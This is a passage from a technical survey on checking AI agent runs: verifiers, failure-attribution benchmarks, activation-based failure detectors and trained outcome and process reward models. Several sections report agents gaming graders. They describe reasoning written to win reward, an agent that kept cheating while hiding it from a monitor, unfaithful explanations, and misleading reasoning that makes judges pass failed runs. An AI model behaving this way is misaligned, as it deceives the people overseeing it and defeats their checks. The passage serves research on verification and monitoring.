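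Another model lists the *obligations* for each claim, meaning conditions that must hold if the claim is true. For the final claim, it works from the task and basic information about the starting environment, without seeing the run. If it saw the run, the agent could lower the standard by declaring that the goal was to pass the tests it was given. Each obligation also specifies what kind of evidence can settle it. Some require evidence from the final state, which in the customer-service example would be an entry in the database rather than a message about a refund.

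A critic then looks for mistakes in the list. It tries to describe a case where every condition holds but the claim is false, which would mean a condition is missing. It also looks for a case where the claim is true but a condition fails, which would mean the list is too strict. The critic and the model that writes the obligations have up to four rounds to settle these objections. If any remain, the claim stays unverified.

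For each surviving obligation, one model proposes a check, another carries it out, and a third reviews whether the check was suitable and whether the result supports the conclusion. A check might run a test, inspect a file or do a symbolic calculation. The program then applies fixed rules to reach one of five verdicts on the outcome.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Verified | All obligations hold on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the final state |
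| Supported | All obligations hold, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Every check that could run succeeded, but at least one could not run |
| Unverified | A check crashed or failed review, or all the evidence comes from the agent's record |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that the run breaks a compulsory requirement |

The table follows the rule that uncertainty never counts as a pass. If a check crashes, runs out of time or produces an unreadable result, it doesn't count in the run's favour. Limited evidence can't refute a run either. A mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't refute the outcome, because the final claim has its own requirements and the agent may have reached the right result anyway.

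These rules guard against missing evidence, but not against a model that is confidently wrong, because models still decide what the task requires, which check to run and whether the result is convincing.

### Results on finished runs

Sun and colleagues tested their verifier on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs described earlier, where a perfect choice of runs would solve 86 of the 89 tasks. Using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the verifier chose runs that solved 80. With the same model, the score-based method of Kwok and colleagues chose runs that solved 74.

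The gap of six tasks probably overstates the advantage. The model's probabilities aren't available, so the score-based method had to use printed scores, without the feature that distinguishes it from an ordinary judge. With probabilities from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method's published result on the same runs is about 78. Sun and colleagues also counted a task as solved if a passing run was among those tied for first place. Five broad verdicts can easily produce ties, and a user would still have to pick one of the tied runs.

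In two of the six tasks that the verifier missed, it verified a failed run because it used the agent's own work as the standard of correctness. In two others, it rejected the only passing run because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check. One of these checks needed an image-segmentation model that the test environment didn't have, so all five runs remained unverified.

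A stronger model can avoid some of these mistakes. In one task, the agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth. In one run, the agent got the ranking wrong, but gpt-5.6-luna checked the saved document against the agent's own ranking and gave the verdict "verified". When Sun and colleagues used the stronger gpt-5.6-terra in every role, the verdict was only "partial". gpt-5.6-terra also accepted a correct run of the same task that gpt-5.6-luna had refuted because a version number was missing from the record.

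Both models, however, verified a database recovery by comparing it with the database the agent had repaired. Both also rejected a working video program because it imported `sys`, a standard part of Python, when the task named only three other packages. Sun and colleagues chose these tasks because the weaker model had made mistakes on them, so the comparison doesn't show how often a stronger model would help.

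### Checking while the agent works

The same verifier can check an agent's claims during a run. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the agent receives it and can fix the problem. On two of the three benchmarks below, the agent also had to continue, up to three times, if it tried to stop before the verifier had approved its result.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
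| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| CyberGym, subset | 50 | 37 | 45 |

In one FrontierMath problem, the agent's answer differed from the correct one by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical check to detect. The verifier used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent then found the right one. The agent and the verifier used the same model, so this is self-checking under the earlier definition, but it brings in new evidence and keeps the checks separate from the agent's reasoning.

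Sun and colleagues ran each task only once in each condition. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and 6 only without it. If the verifier made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. Across all three benchmarks, the split was 30 to 9, which is hard to explain by chance.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from verification itself. Adding the verifier made runs take roughly ten times as long, and the agent got extra chances to continue. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that had the same additional computing time but no verifier, so some of the gain might have come from letting the agent work longer or try again. Checking finished runs was also slow, taking tens of minutes per run, while the score-based method took seconds per comparison.

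## What can a checker learn from the record of a run and the agent's reasoning?

A checker that can't open the agent's files or rerun its programs has only the record of the run, which contains the actions, the tool results and usually some of the agent's written reasoning. Developers use this record to tell whether a run failed and, if so, which step needs fixing.

### What counts as the faulty step

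Researchers call the search for the responsible step *failure attribution*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this step by imagining a correction. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, and let everything after it go correctly too. If the corrected run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾, succeeds, the mistake was a *decisive error*. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts:

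t* = the smallest t for which τ fails and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds.

Read literally, this always picks the first mistake in the run, even if the agent later repaired that mistake and failed for another reason. Everything before the mistake was right and everything after it is now right, so the corrected run must succeed. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistake, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective.

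Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. Suppose an airline agent misreads a date at step 4, cancels the wrong booking at step 9 and tells the customer at step 12 that all is well. They would choose step 9 rather than step 4, because the agent could still have noticed its first mistake before cancelling the booking. If a second agent was supposed to check the cancellation before it went through and missed the error, they would blame that agent instead.

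People disagree about such labels even when they share a definition. Chen and colleagues had experts label 220 failures and measured their agreement before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 for the responsible agent or component and 0.64 for the step.

### The first benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failures by teams of agents that answer research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own first labels. A checker's *agent accuracy* is the share of failures for which it names the right agent, and its *step accuracy* is the share for which it names the exact step the experts labelled.

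Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to find the mistake in a run's record. They gave it the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or had it repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. The best step accuracy was 25.5% on 126 runs by automatically assembled teams, where random guessing would score about 12%, and 8.8% on 58 runs by Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, where guessing would score about 4%. The Magentic-One runs are much longer, averaging about 52 steps compared with 9.

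In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the checker has a harder task. It must find and classify every error in a run, such as misreading a tool's output, repeating the same call, or exceeding a service's rate limit. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Annotators found 841 errors in 148 runs, almost six per run. When a run contains that many errors, choosing one as the cause of the failure is partly a matter of convention.

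### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif found that a high step accuracy can come entirely from such a convention. Their benchmark, SILENT-Bench, uses the simulated customer-service tasks of tau-bench, where a program can look for the point of no return by *replay*. The program stops the run at successive points, applies the correct actions to the database as the run has left it, and checks whether they still produce the target. The decisive step is the earliest change after which they no longer do.

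Replay found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the others, the agent stopped when it could still have reached the goal, often by handing the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif label these failures at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run. On three sets of runs where giving up was common, a rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o read the runs and did worse on all three sets because it tended to look for an early cause.

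GPT-4o's prompt did not explain this convention. When Naagarajan and Streif explained it to another judge, Mistral-24B, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%, close to the 88% for always naming the last step. So a judge can analyze a run correctly and still score badly because it uses a different definition of "decisive". The last-step rule can score well without any analysis of the run. But on 38 failures where replay could confirm a step, the best rule based only on position scored 44%, about the same as the 43% for random guessing.

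Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting

gain = step accuracy − accuracy of the best position-only rule,

where the rules always name the first, middle or last step. Under this correction, the original Who&When results show no clear skill. On the automatically assembled teams, the best result was about nine points above always naming the first step, a difference that could be due to chance. On the hand-designed team, it was below always naming the last step.

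Several later systems keep an advantage. CORRECT retrieves patterns of earlier errors, CHIEF builds a graph of causes, RAFFLES reasons about possible faults, and AgenTracer-8B is a small model trained for the task. The table gives their published step accuracies.

| Method | Automatically assembled teams | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Best position-only rule | 15.9% | 12.1% |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | 17.2% |
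| AgenTracer-8B | 42.9% | 20.7% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF | not given | 29.3% |

All three results in the first column are clearly above the rule. Because the second column covers only 58 runs, only RAFFLES and CHIEF are clearly above the rule there. AgenTracer-8B scored 42.9% when it was also given the correct answer to the task. Without the answer it scored 37.3%, which is still above the rule.

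The choice of rule also matters. On the automatically assembled teams, always naming the *second* step is right 26% of the time, slightly better than the best original method. The three later systems still do much better.

### Newer models and fuller records

General models have improved much since 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models directly. Their step accuracy was 43–52% on the automatically assembled teams and 25–39% on the hand-designed one, similar to or better than the specialised systems. Judging by the percentages, the test sets had only 63 and 28 runs. The labels have also been public since 2025, so the models may have seen some in training.

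*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures. It scores automatic auditors before a run, when they know only the agent's set-up; during it, when they see the record so far; and after it. The test on finished runs used the 126 automatically assembled Who&When teams, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 45.2% of these runs. In separate repeated tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. So the newest models tested still miss the labelled step in about half of these fairly short runs.

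Finding the right step can be much harder in longer runs. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, prompted with the whole record, found it in only 2–4% of the failures in a set called AgentErrata. A more structured method using the same models reached 28–31%. A structured method adds less where simple prompting already works. *BLADE* (2026), which checks how agents use the information available to them, averaged 57.6% over five sets of failures, compared with 52.0% for a single prompt.

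One reason for the remaining errors is that the consequences of a mistake can be easier to notice than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Who&When run in which the agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the following steps trying to recover. A checker that scores each step separately may pick one of those attempts as the mistake, because they look worse than a single click.

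Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to correct for this using a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while reading text. Their method gives each step a suspicion score based on its activations. It then uses the model's attention pattern to estimate which earlier steps each later step depends on, and passes part of the later step's score back to those earlier steps. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the method reached 47.6% and 34.5% on the two parts of Who&When. It needs no labelled steps for training, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose its settings.

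Zheng and colleagues also examined the activations of small models. Qwen 7B identified the labelled step in 13% of the 63 runs when shown each run one step at a time, but a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on its activations, found the step in 48%. They conclude that the model encodes more than its answers show. The activations evidently contain useful information, but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled runs. It could pick up the annotators' conventions and the usual position of the labelled step, which the prompted model was not given. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that without such training, activations separate faulty steps from the others only weakly.

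Sometimes the record doesn't contain the cause of a failure. Who&When includes what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. If an agent searched for the wrong year, for example, its output doesn't show whether it misread its instructions or received the wrong year from another agent. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably traced from such a record. On their own 220 failures, which come with complete records, a checking agent found the labelled step 30% of the time when it had everything and 17% when it lacked the inputs and the description of the system.

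When the checker could rerun the system from a suspected step to see whether a correction helped, its accuracy rose from 30% to 33%, or from 67 failures judged correctly to 73. For this task, a complete record helped much more than being able to rerun the system. The checker also had the correct answer to the original question in these tests. Without that answer, its accuracy with the complete record fell to 26%.

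### Detecting that a run failed

All of these tests start from a run known to have failed. In ordinary use, someone first has to determine whether a run failed, and most of the judges described earlier do this poorly from text alone. Naagarajan and Streif instead tried to detect failures from the agent's activations.

They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, just before each action. From successful runs, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d numbers in this internal state h. The score of a step is then its distance from a normal step,

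z = √( (1/d) Σ ((h − μ)/σ)² ),

and the score of a run is the highest z among its steps. The method needs examples of success but none of failure.

This score reached an AUROC of 0.787 on 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 succeeded. Transcript length reached 0.640, and the Mistral-24B judge described earlier reached only 0.433. That judge used one fixed prompt and had no access to the database.

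Some of the detector's advantage comes from things a much simpler method could measure. Counting the steps in the run gives an AUROC of 0.716, and correcting for transcript length lowers the activation score's AUROC to 0.679. On a separate set of runs in which no tool returned an error, its AUROC was 0.624, with an uncertainty range reaching down to 0.52, barely better than chance. A detector would be most useful for failures in runs like these, because nothing visible went wrong.

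False alarms are the bigger practical problem. Naagarajan and Streif combined the activation score with tool errors and a measure of unusual text, and set the cut-off so that 10% of successful runs would be flagged. This caught 63% of failures. If 50 of every 1,000 runs fail, the method would flag about 32 failures and 95 successful runs, so only 25% of flagged runs would be failures. If 10 of every 1,000 fail, that share falls to 6%. The flags could still help a person decide which runs to read first, but they would be a poor way to reject runs automatically.

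The detector also needs successful runs from each domain and a fresh calibration when the agent changes. It reads the model's activations, so customers who use a closed model through a company's service normally can't run it. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models, and from failures in which the agent gave up. On arithmetic problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, the activation score was usually less accurate.

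Length is also unreliable because its relationship to failure changes with the task. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on the airline tasks but slightly shorter on the retail tasks. They were also shorter in the coding runs of CatchBench, where Zhao and colleagues found that length and simple counts predicted failure well. When they used a flexible statistical model to account for length and these counts, adding information about how the steps depended on each other did not clearly improve the predictions.

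Early warnings on the same coding runs need careful interpretation. A predictor that used only size reached an AUROC of 0.794 a quarter of the way through each run. That point was set using the run's eventual length, so the size there reveals how long the run will be, which is information that a monitor watching a live agent doesn't have. On the customer-service runs, where size is not very informative, no method reached 0.70 at any stage, even with the complete record.

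Zhao and colleagues found another shortcut in their test of agent set-ups before a run, in which the auditor must flag tools the agent has but doesn't need. One of the test's six sources always listed the needed tool first, so a rule that ignored the tools' names and flagged all but the first got a perfect score on that source.

### What written reasoning adds

Actions alone often don't show why an agent did something. When GPT-5.2 added the undocumented `edit_only` parameter to its Django patch, the source of the idea was clear only from its reasoning. A checker may also find an assumption in the reasoning, such as which date the user meant, and can compare it with the request.

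A stated intention can also help a checker locate a mistake. In one run in TRAIL, the agent wrote that it would call its search agent with a detailed task, but the code it ran only printed the task on the screen, so the search agent never received it. The plan was sensible and the code ran without an error, so the fault is obvious only when a checker reads them together.

Checking reasoning step by step became prominent in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps of written solutions. This is *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step instead of only on the final answer. When choosing among many solutions to each competition mathematics problem in a test set, the process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4%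 for a model trained on final answers.

In mathematics, the written steps are the work itself, so a reader can check a line of algebra against the line before it. An agent's reasoning mostly describes things outside the text. If the agent writes "the filter is now set", a checker has to look at the page to know whether that is true, because the same model may have clicked the wrong box. The reasoning can help a checker decide where to look, but it can't establish that the action worked. This is why the Universal Verifier gives screenshots precedence when they conflict with what the agent wrote.

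A model's reasoning can also misstate how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is called *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons instead.

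False claims about the world usually matter more for correctness than false accounts of the model's motives, and they are easier to detect because tool results or screenshots can expose them. False accounts of motives matter most when someone wants to know why a run went wrong. If the agent with the eigenvalue shortcut had written that it considered extreme matrices irrelevant, that would be some evidence that it had misjudged the task, but it might still have been aiming only to pass the tests.

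*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's misleading reasoning can make judges pass failed runs, even when the actions and screenshots in the record are genuine.

### Why a developer might hide the reasoning from the grader

This weakness becomes more serious during reinforcement learning. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning and is slightly more likely to pass a run that includes the sentence "I have double-checked the result". The agent can earn more reward by writing that sentence, which is easier than checking. Over many rounds of training, the sentence would become common whether or not the agent had checked anything. The grader would pass more failed runs, and a human reader would learn less from the reasoning.

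Penalising bad reasoning can make an agent's reasoning less useful for detecting cheating. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding agent during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the agent kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders are not given GPT-6 Astra's reasoning during reinforcement learning. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that earns a higher grade. But it also means the reasoning can't be used to distinguish a careful solution from a lucky one, and the grade must be based on the actions and their results.

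Reasoning can become less informative even when it is hidden. OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less *monitorable*, meaning that it is harder to tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. Rewards for the answer and actions can still change the reasoning, since the same model produces all three. For example, training might favour shorter reasoning that leaves out steps a reader would need. A developer can still have a separate monitor read the reasoning, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward.

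## How are verifiers fine-tuned on labelled runs?

The word-counting program that Advani trained on labelled customer-service runs was better at finding false claims of success than any of the prompted judges. Developers can also use labelled runs to train a language model to check other runs. They collect runs, label each one as correct or failed, balance the two groups, fine-tune the model to predict the labels, and test it on tasks it hasn't seen.

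### Building the training set

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed this recipe for coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, first released in December 2024. They prepared 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, each with tests for the finished code. They then collected runs from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned for such tasks.

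The tests supplied the labels. Labelling runs this way takes little effort, but the verifier then learns to predict whether a run passes the tests. Any wrong code that the tests accept therefore becomes a training example of correct work.

Only about 8% of the GPT-4o and Claude runs solved their task, so a verifier that always answered "failed" would have been right on about 92% of them. Pan and colleagues therefore trained on 1,318 successful runs and an equal number of failed ones. They balanced successes and failures separately within the GPT-4o and Claude runs and within their own agent's runs. Otherwise, most successes might have come from one group, and the verifier could have scored well by recognising which group a run came from.

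Training on equal numbers of successful and failed runs doesn't remove every shortcut. Easy tasks produce most of the successes and hard tasks most of the failures, so a verifier can reach decent accuracy by judging how hard the task looks, but this doesn't help it choose among runs on the same task. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues used at most two successful runs per task, which reduces the weight of easy tasks.

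Balancing also makes scores too high when the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a verifier trained on half successes and half failures gives a run a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is correct. If the agent really succeeds in only 20% of its runs, the odds before reading the run are 1 to 4 instead of even. Correcting for this lowers the run's odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance of being correct. The correction doesn't change which run ranks highest, but it matters to a developer who accepts every run above a fixed cut-off.

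Pan and colleagues ran the final test on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from different projects than the training tasks. A verifier that had only memorised details of the training projects would therefore be unlikely to do well.

### From an answer to a score

The verifier reads the task, the run and the resulting patch, and then answers YES or NO. Its score compares the probabilities it gives to these two words:

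s = P(YES) ÷ (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60, NO 0.20, and all other words together 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

Training makes the scores match the labels by reducing the *cross-entropy loss*,

loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

where y is 1 for a correct run and 0 for a failed one. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.75 gives a loss of 0.29 if the run was correct and 1.39 if it failed. A score of 0.99 for a failed run would give a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on the model.

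Pan and colleagues trained the model to produce the right word, so the loss for a correct run is −log P(YES), or 0.51 in this example. The two versions are nearly the same when the model gives almost no probability to words other than YES and NO.

The result is an outcome reward model. If a run of 40 steps failed, nothing in its label indicates which step was to blame.

### Choosing among a coding agent's runs

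In the SWE-Gym experiments, one 32-billion-parameter agent solved 19.7% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks, in a single run. It solved 26.3% when a trained verifier chose among eight runs. On SWE-bench Verified, another agent went from 20.6% with one run to 32.0% when a verifier chose among sixteen. Choosing a successful run whenever there was one would have reached 42.8%, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible gain. Current agents are far stronger than these, so they leave a verifier fewer failures to avoid.

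Verifiers did better when trained on the agent's own runs as well as runs by GPT-4o and Claude. Choosing among eight runs, a verifier trained on both reached about 27% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained only on GPT-4o and Claude runs levelled off at around 22%, barely above the agent's single-run result. A verifier seems to need examples of its own agent's mistakes, which suggests that developers should collect new runs when they change the agent.

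Training fewer parameters also helped with so few examples. With eight runs, Pan and colleagues got 29.8% by training a small set of added parameters, compared with 27.2% by adjusting the whole model.

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) combined a similar verifier with tests. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 5,700 balanced runs to answer YES or NO. They also trained a second agent to write new tests for each task, and ran the project's existing tests to catch patches that broke something else. Their coding agent made 26 runs on each task in SWE-bench Verified.

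| How the final patch is chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single run, no choice | 34.4% |
| Trained verifier | 42.8% |
| Existing and generated tests | 43.7% |
| Trained verifier and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Trained verifier, existing and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

The combination works because tests and the trained verifier have different weaknesses. Tests run the code, but for most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. Many of the tests failed to reproduce the bug or rejected even the correct fix. For a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed the correct ones.

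The trained verifier gives each run a finer score, so it rarely produces ties, but it never runs the code. Jain and colleagues combine the two by first keeping only the n runs with the highest verifier scores. Among these, they discard patches that do worse than the best on the existing tests, and then calculate

combined score = number of generated tests passed + s.

Since the verifier score s is between 0 and 1, it mostly breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. Suppose patches A and B each pass seven generated tests and have verifier scores of 0.9 and 0.4, while patch C passes eight but scores only 0.05. C would win on tests alone, but if its low score keeps it out of the top n, the combined method selects A. Keeping only the top n patches by verifier score raised the share of solved tasks from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably by limiting the damage from toxic tests.

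More than half of the improvement over the verifier alone came from adding the project's existing tests, which require no training. A developer who already has such tests can therefore get much of the benefit with little extra effort.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning. They cite a failed run in which the verifier's attention was concentrated on passages such as "The fix works", and it wrongly answered YES. But when they trained a verifier without the reasoning, the share of solved tasks fell only from 42.8% to 41.4%. Training on the patch alone lowered it to 37.6%. So most of the useful information in the run was available from the actions and their results, which are better evidence than the agent's claims.

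### Where step labels come from

A process reward model gives a score to every step, using only the run up to that point. If rₜ is the score for step t and yₜ is its label, training reduces the same loss, summed over the steps:

loss = −Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

The difficulty is in obtaining the labels, since a test suite labels only the finished work.

People can label the steps by reading the run. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels for how effective each action was in runs by agents that use tools. Earlier collections of this kind mostly covered mathematics or gave one verdict on a whole run. Human labels are expensive, and the labelling by Chen and colleagues showed that even experts often disagree about which step caused a failure.

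One way to save work is to find only the first faulty step, then label everything before it correct and everything after it incorrect. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this as a common approach in mathematics, where later lines usually depend on the mistake. The same rule can mislabel an agent's steps. If the agent opens the wrong menu at step 5 and closes it at step 6, the rule labels the repair as another mistake.

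#### Sampled continuations

A developer can label a step without human annotators by having a model finish the task several times from the end of that step. If K of N continuations succeed, the label can be K/N. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this a soft label, and calls the label hard if it is 1 when at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

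*SCAN* (2025) points out that these labels measure whether the model can finish the task from that point, not whether the step was correct. Suppose a step is correct, but the task is so hard that the model finishes it only 5% of the time. All eight continuations will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so the hard label for this correct step will usually be 0. If a step is wrong but the model can recover from it 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, so the wrong step will usually be labelled 1.

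Soft labels also vary by chance. If the true chance of success is 50%, a label based on eight continuations will be 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, about 29% of the time. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training on the count of K successes in N attempts, because a model trained to match the labels exactly may fit this noise.

For agents, the extra computation is often a bigger problem. Labelling each step of a 40-step run with eight continuations would take about 6,000 more steps, if the continuations are about as long as the rest of the original run. The developer must also restore the environment before each continuation, which isn't possible on someone else's live website. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the method unreliable for agents and infeasible on long, complex tasks.

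A binary search for the first faulty step reduces the number of places to test from 40 to about six. It tests the middle of the run and then continues in the half that must contain the error. This assumes that a run stays wrong once it has gone wrong, but agents often repair their mistakes.

### Planted errors and rollback

Another way to get step labels is to insert a mistake into a good run. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a verifier that identifies the faulty step, so that the agent doesn't have to redo the whole run. If the verifier finds a mistake at step 9 of a long run, the developer can restore the state from before that step and let the agent try again from there.

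Liu and colleagues started with about 34,000 expert runs in mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. In some runs, they altered one step, for example by introducing a false assumption, calling a tool with the wrong arguments or adding a pointless loop. In others, they made the task impossible or already complete, and had the agent carry on regardless. A language model then wrote the remaining steps so that they followed from the change. Liu and colleagues paired the resulting 31,742 faulty runs with the originals.

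The researchers chose which step to alter, so they knew where each error was. In a sample of 500 runs, human reviewers agreed with 94.5% of the locations. That shows that the labels mark the right steps, but not that the errors resemble those agents make on their own. The text after the altered step also comes from a different source than the text before it, so a verifier may learn to recognise the change in style rather than the error.

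In early tests, models found the labelled step up to about 71.5% of the time, often without identifying what was wrong with it. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a location as correct only if the verifier's description of the error also resembled the recorded one. The required similarity was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some lucky guesses may still count.

TrajAD is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under this stricter measure, it found and described 5.5% of the errors before training and 53.8% afterwards. An untrained model twice the size found and described 5.8%. The F1 score for detecting whether a run contained any error, which combines precision and recall, rose from 70.4% to 81.8%. Training therefore helped most with finding the exact step, although some of this gain may come from learning the dataset's conventions for describing and placing errors.

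Liu and colleagues also trained a version of TrajAD without the simulated physical tasks and tested it on those tasks. It detected faulty runs about as well as a verifier trained on all five areas, with an F1 score of 83.1% compared with 83.8%, but it located only 38.3% of the errors, compared with 52.5%. Because the same procedure had planted the errors in every area, these results are little evidence of how well TrajAD would find natural mistakes.

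More training data didn't always help. A verifier trained on 50,000 runs located 61.0% of the errors, while the one trained on the full set located 53.8%.

Rollback depends on the verifier locating the error accurately. If it flags a step too late, the mistake stays in the run, and if it flags one too early, the agent repeats good work. Some actions can't be undone. The experiments measured how well TrajAD found planted errors, not whether agents solved more tasks after rolling back.

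### Checking only selected steps

Choosing among finished runs requires completing all of them, so a developer may prefer to catch a bad action before the agent takes it. SWE-VERIFIER, which Zou and colleagues published in October 2026, does this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that scores each proposed action from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier scores all the candidates and chooses the best.

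The training data began with 500 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, Zou and colleagues sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models, removed near-duplicates and carried out the rest to record their immediate results. GPT-5.6 then scored the actions given those results. This produced 30,000 labelled actions from 6,000 steps. In use, the small verifier has to judge an action before it is carried out, so training teaches it to predict the result.

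Labels from a stronger model also carry over that model's mistakes, and they can depend on the prompt. In one example, the agent had to fix how a program recognises certain repository addresses. Zou and colleagues thought the agent should confirm the reported failure before rewriting any code. The labelling model chose a wrong action when it had only the proposed actions, and a different wrong action when it also had their results. It chose to confirm the failure when the prompt also required a checklist.

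Zou and colleagues trained three versions of the verifier. "Score only" gives a score directly, "joint rubric" writes criteria and a score together, and "two-stage rubric" writes the criteria first and scores the action in a separate call. They tested these with two agents on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Costs in the table are relative to the agent without a verifier and exclude the cost of running the small verifier.

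| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | Steps checked | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost | Steps checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 75.47% | 1.00 | 0% | 72.60% | 1.00 | 0% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, choosing among 3 runs | 75.85% | 3.50 | – | 74.30% | 4.19 | – |
| Oracle selection among 3 runs | 82.20% | 3.00 | – | 80.60% | 3.00 | – |
| Agent checks itself at every step | 75.27% | 3.35 | 100% | 72.67% | 3.99 | 100% |
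| Untrained small model at every step | 76.40% | 2.26 | 100% | 72.53% | 2.03 | 100% |
| Untrained small model, selected steps | 76.93% | 1.20 | 12.61% | 73.60% | 1.17 | 8.01% |
| Trained, score only | 76.93% | 1.05 | 0.45% | 73.20% | 1.11 | 3.94% |
| Trained, joint rubric | 76.87% | 1.14 | 3.40% | 73.93% | 1.08 | 3.54% |
| Trained, two-stage rubric | 77.20% | 1.09 | 3.43% | 74.27% | 1.13 | 3.59% |

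The best trained version solved 1.73 percentage points more tasks than the agent alone with MiniMax, and 1.67 points more with DeepSeek. The oracle figures aren't a strict limit for SWE-VERIFIER, because it can steer an agent to a solution that none of the three finished runs contains.

### How much of the gain comes from training?

The untrained rows make it possible to split up the gain, in percentage points.

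| Change | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Add an untrained small model at every step | +0.93 | −0.07 |
| Use it only at selected steps | +0.53 | +1.07 |
| Train it and add the two-stage rubric | +0.27 | +0.67 |
| Total | +1.73 | +1.67 |

With MiniMax, the untrained selective verifier provides 84% of the improvement, and training adds about one task in 500. With DeepSeek, the untrained verifier provides 60%, and training adds about three tasks. These small gains may not come from training alone, because the two-stage version also makes a separate call to write its criteria. The score-only version is a cleaner comparison. It solved as many tasks as the untrained model with MiniMax, and its solve rate was 0.4 points lower with DeepSeek.

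All these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated tests. The published margins are as large as 1.4 points for MiniMax without a verifier and about 1 point for the two-stage version with either agent. With MiniMax, the score-only version checked so few steps that it intervened only about 100 times in 500 tasks, so it is harder to attribute its whole gain of 1.46 points to better actions. Zou and colleagues also chose the MiniMax thresholds using 202 of the same 500 tasks. The DeepSeek results are a fairer test because they did not tune the threshold separately for that agent.

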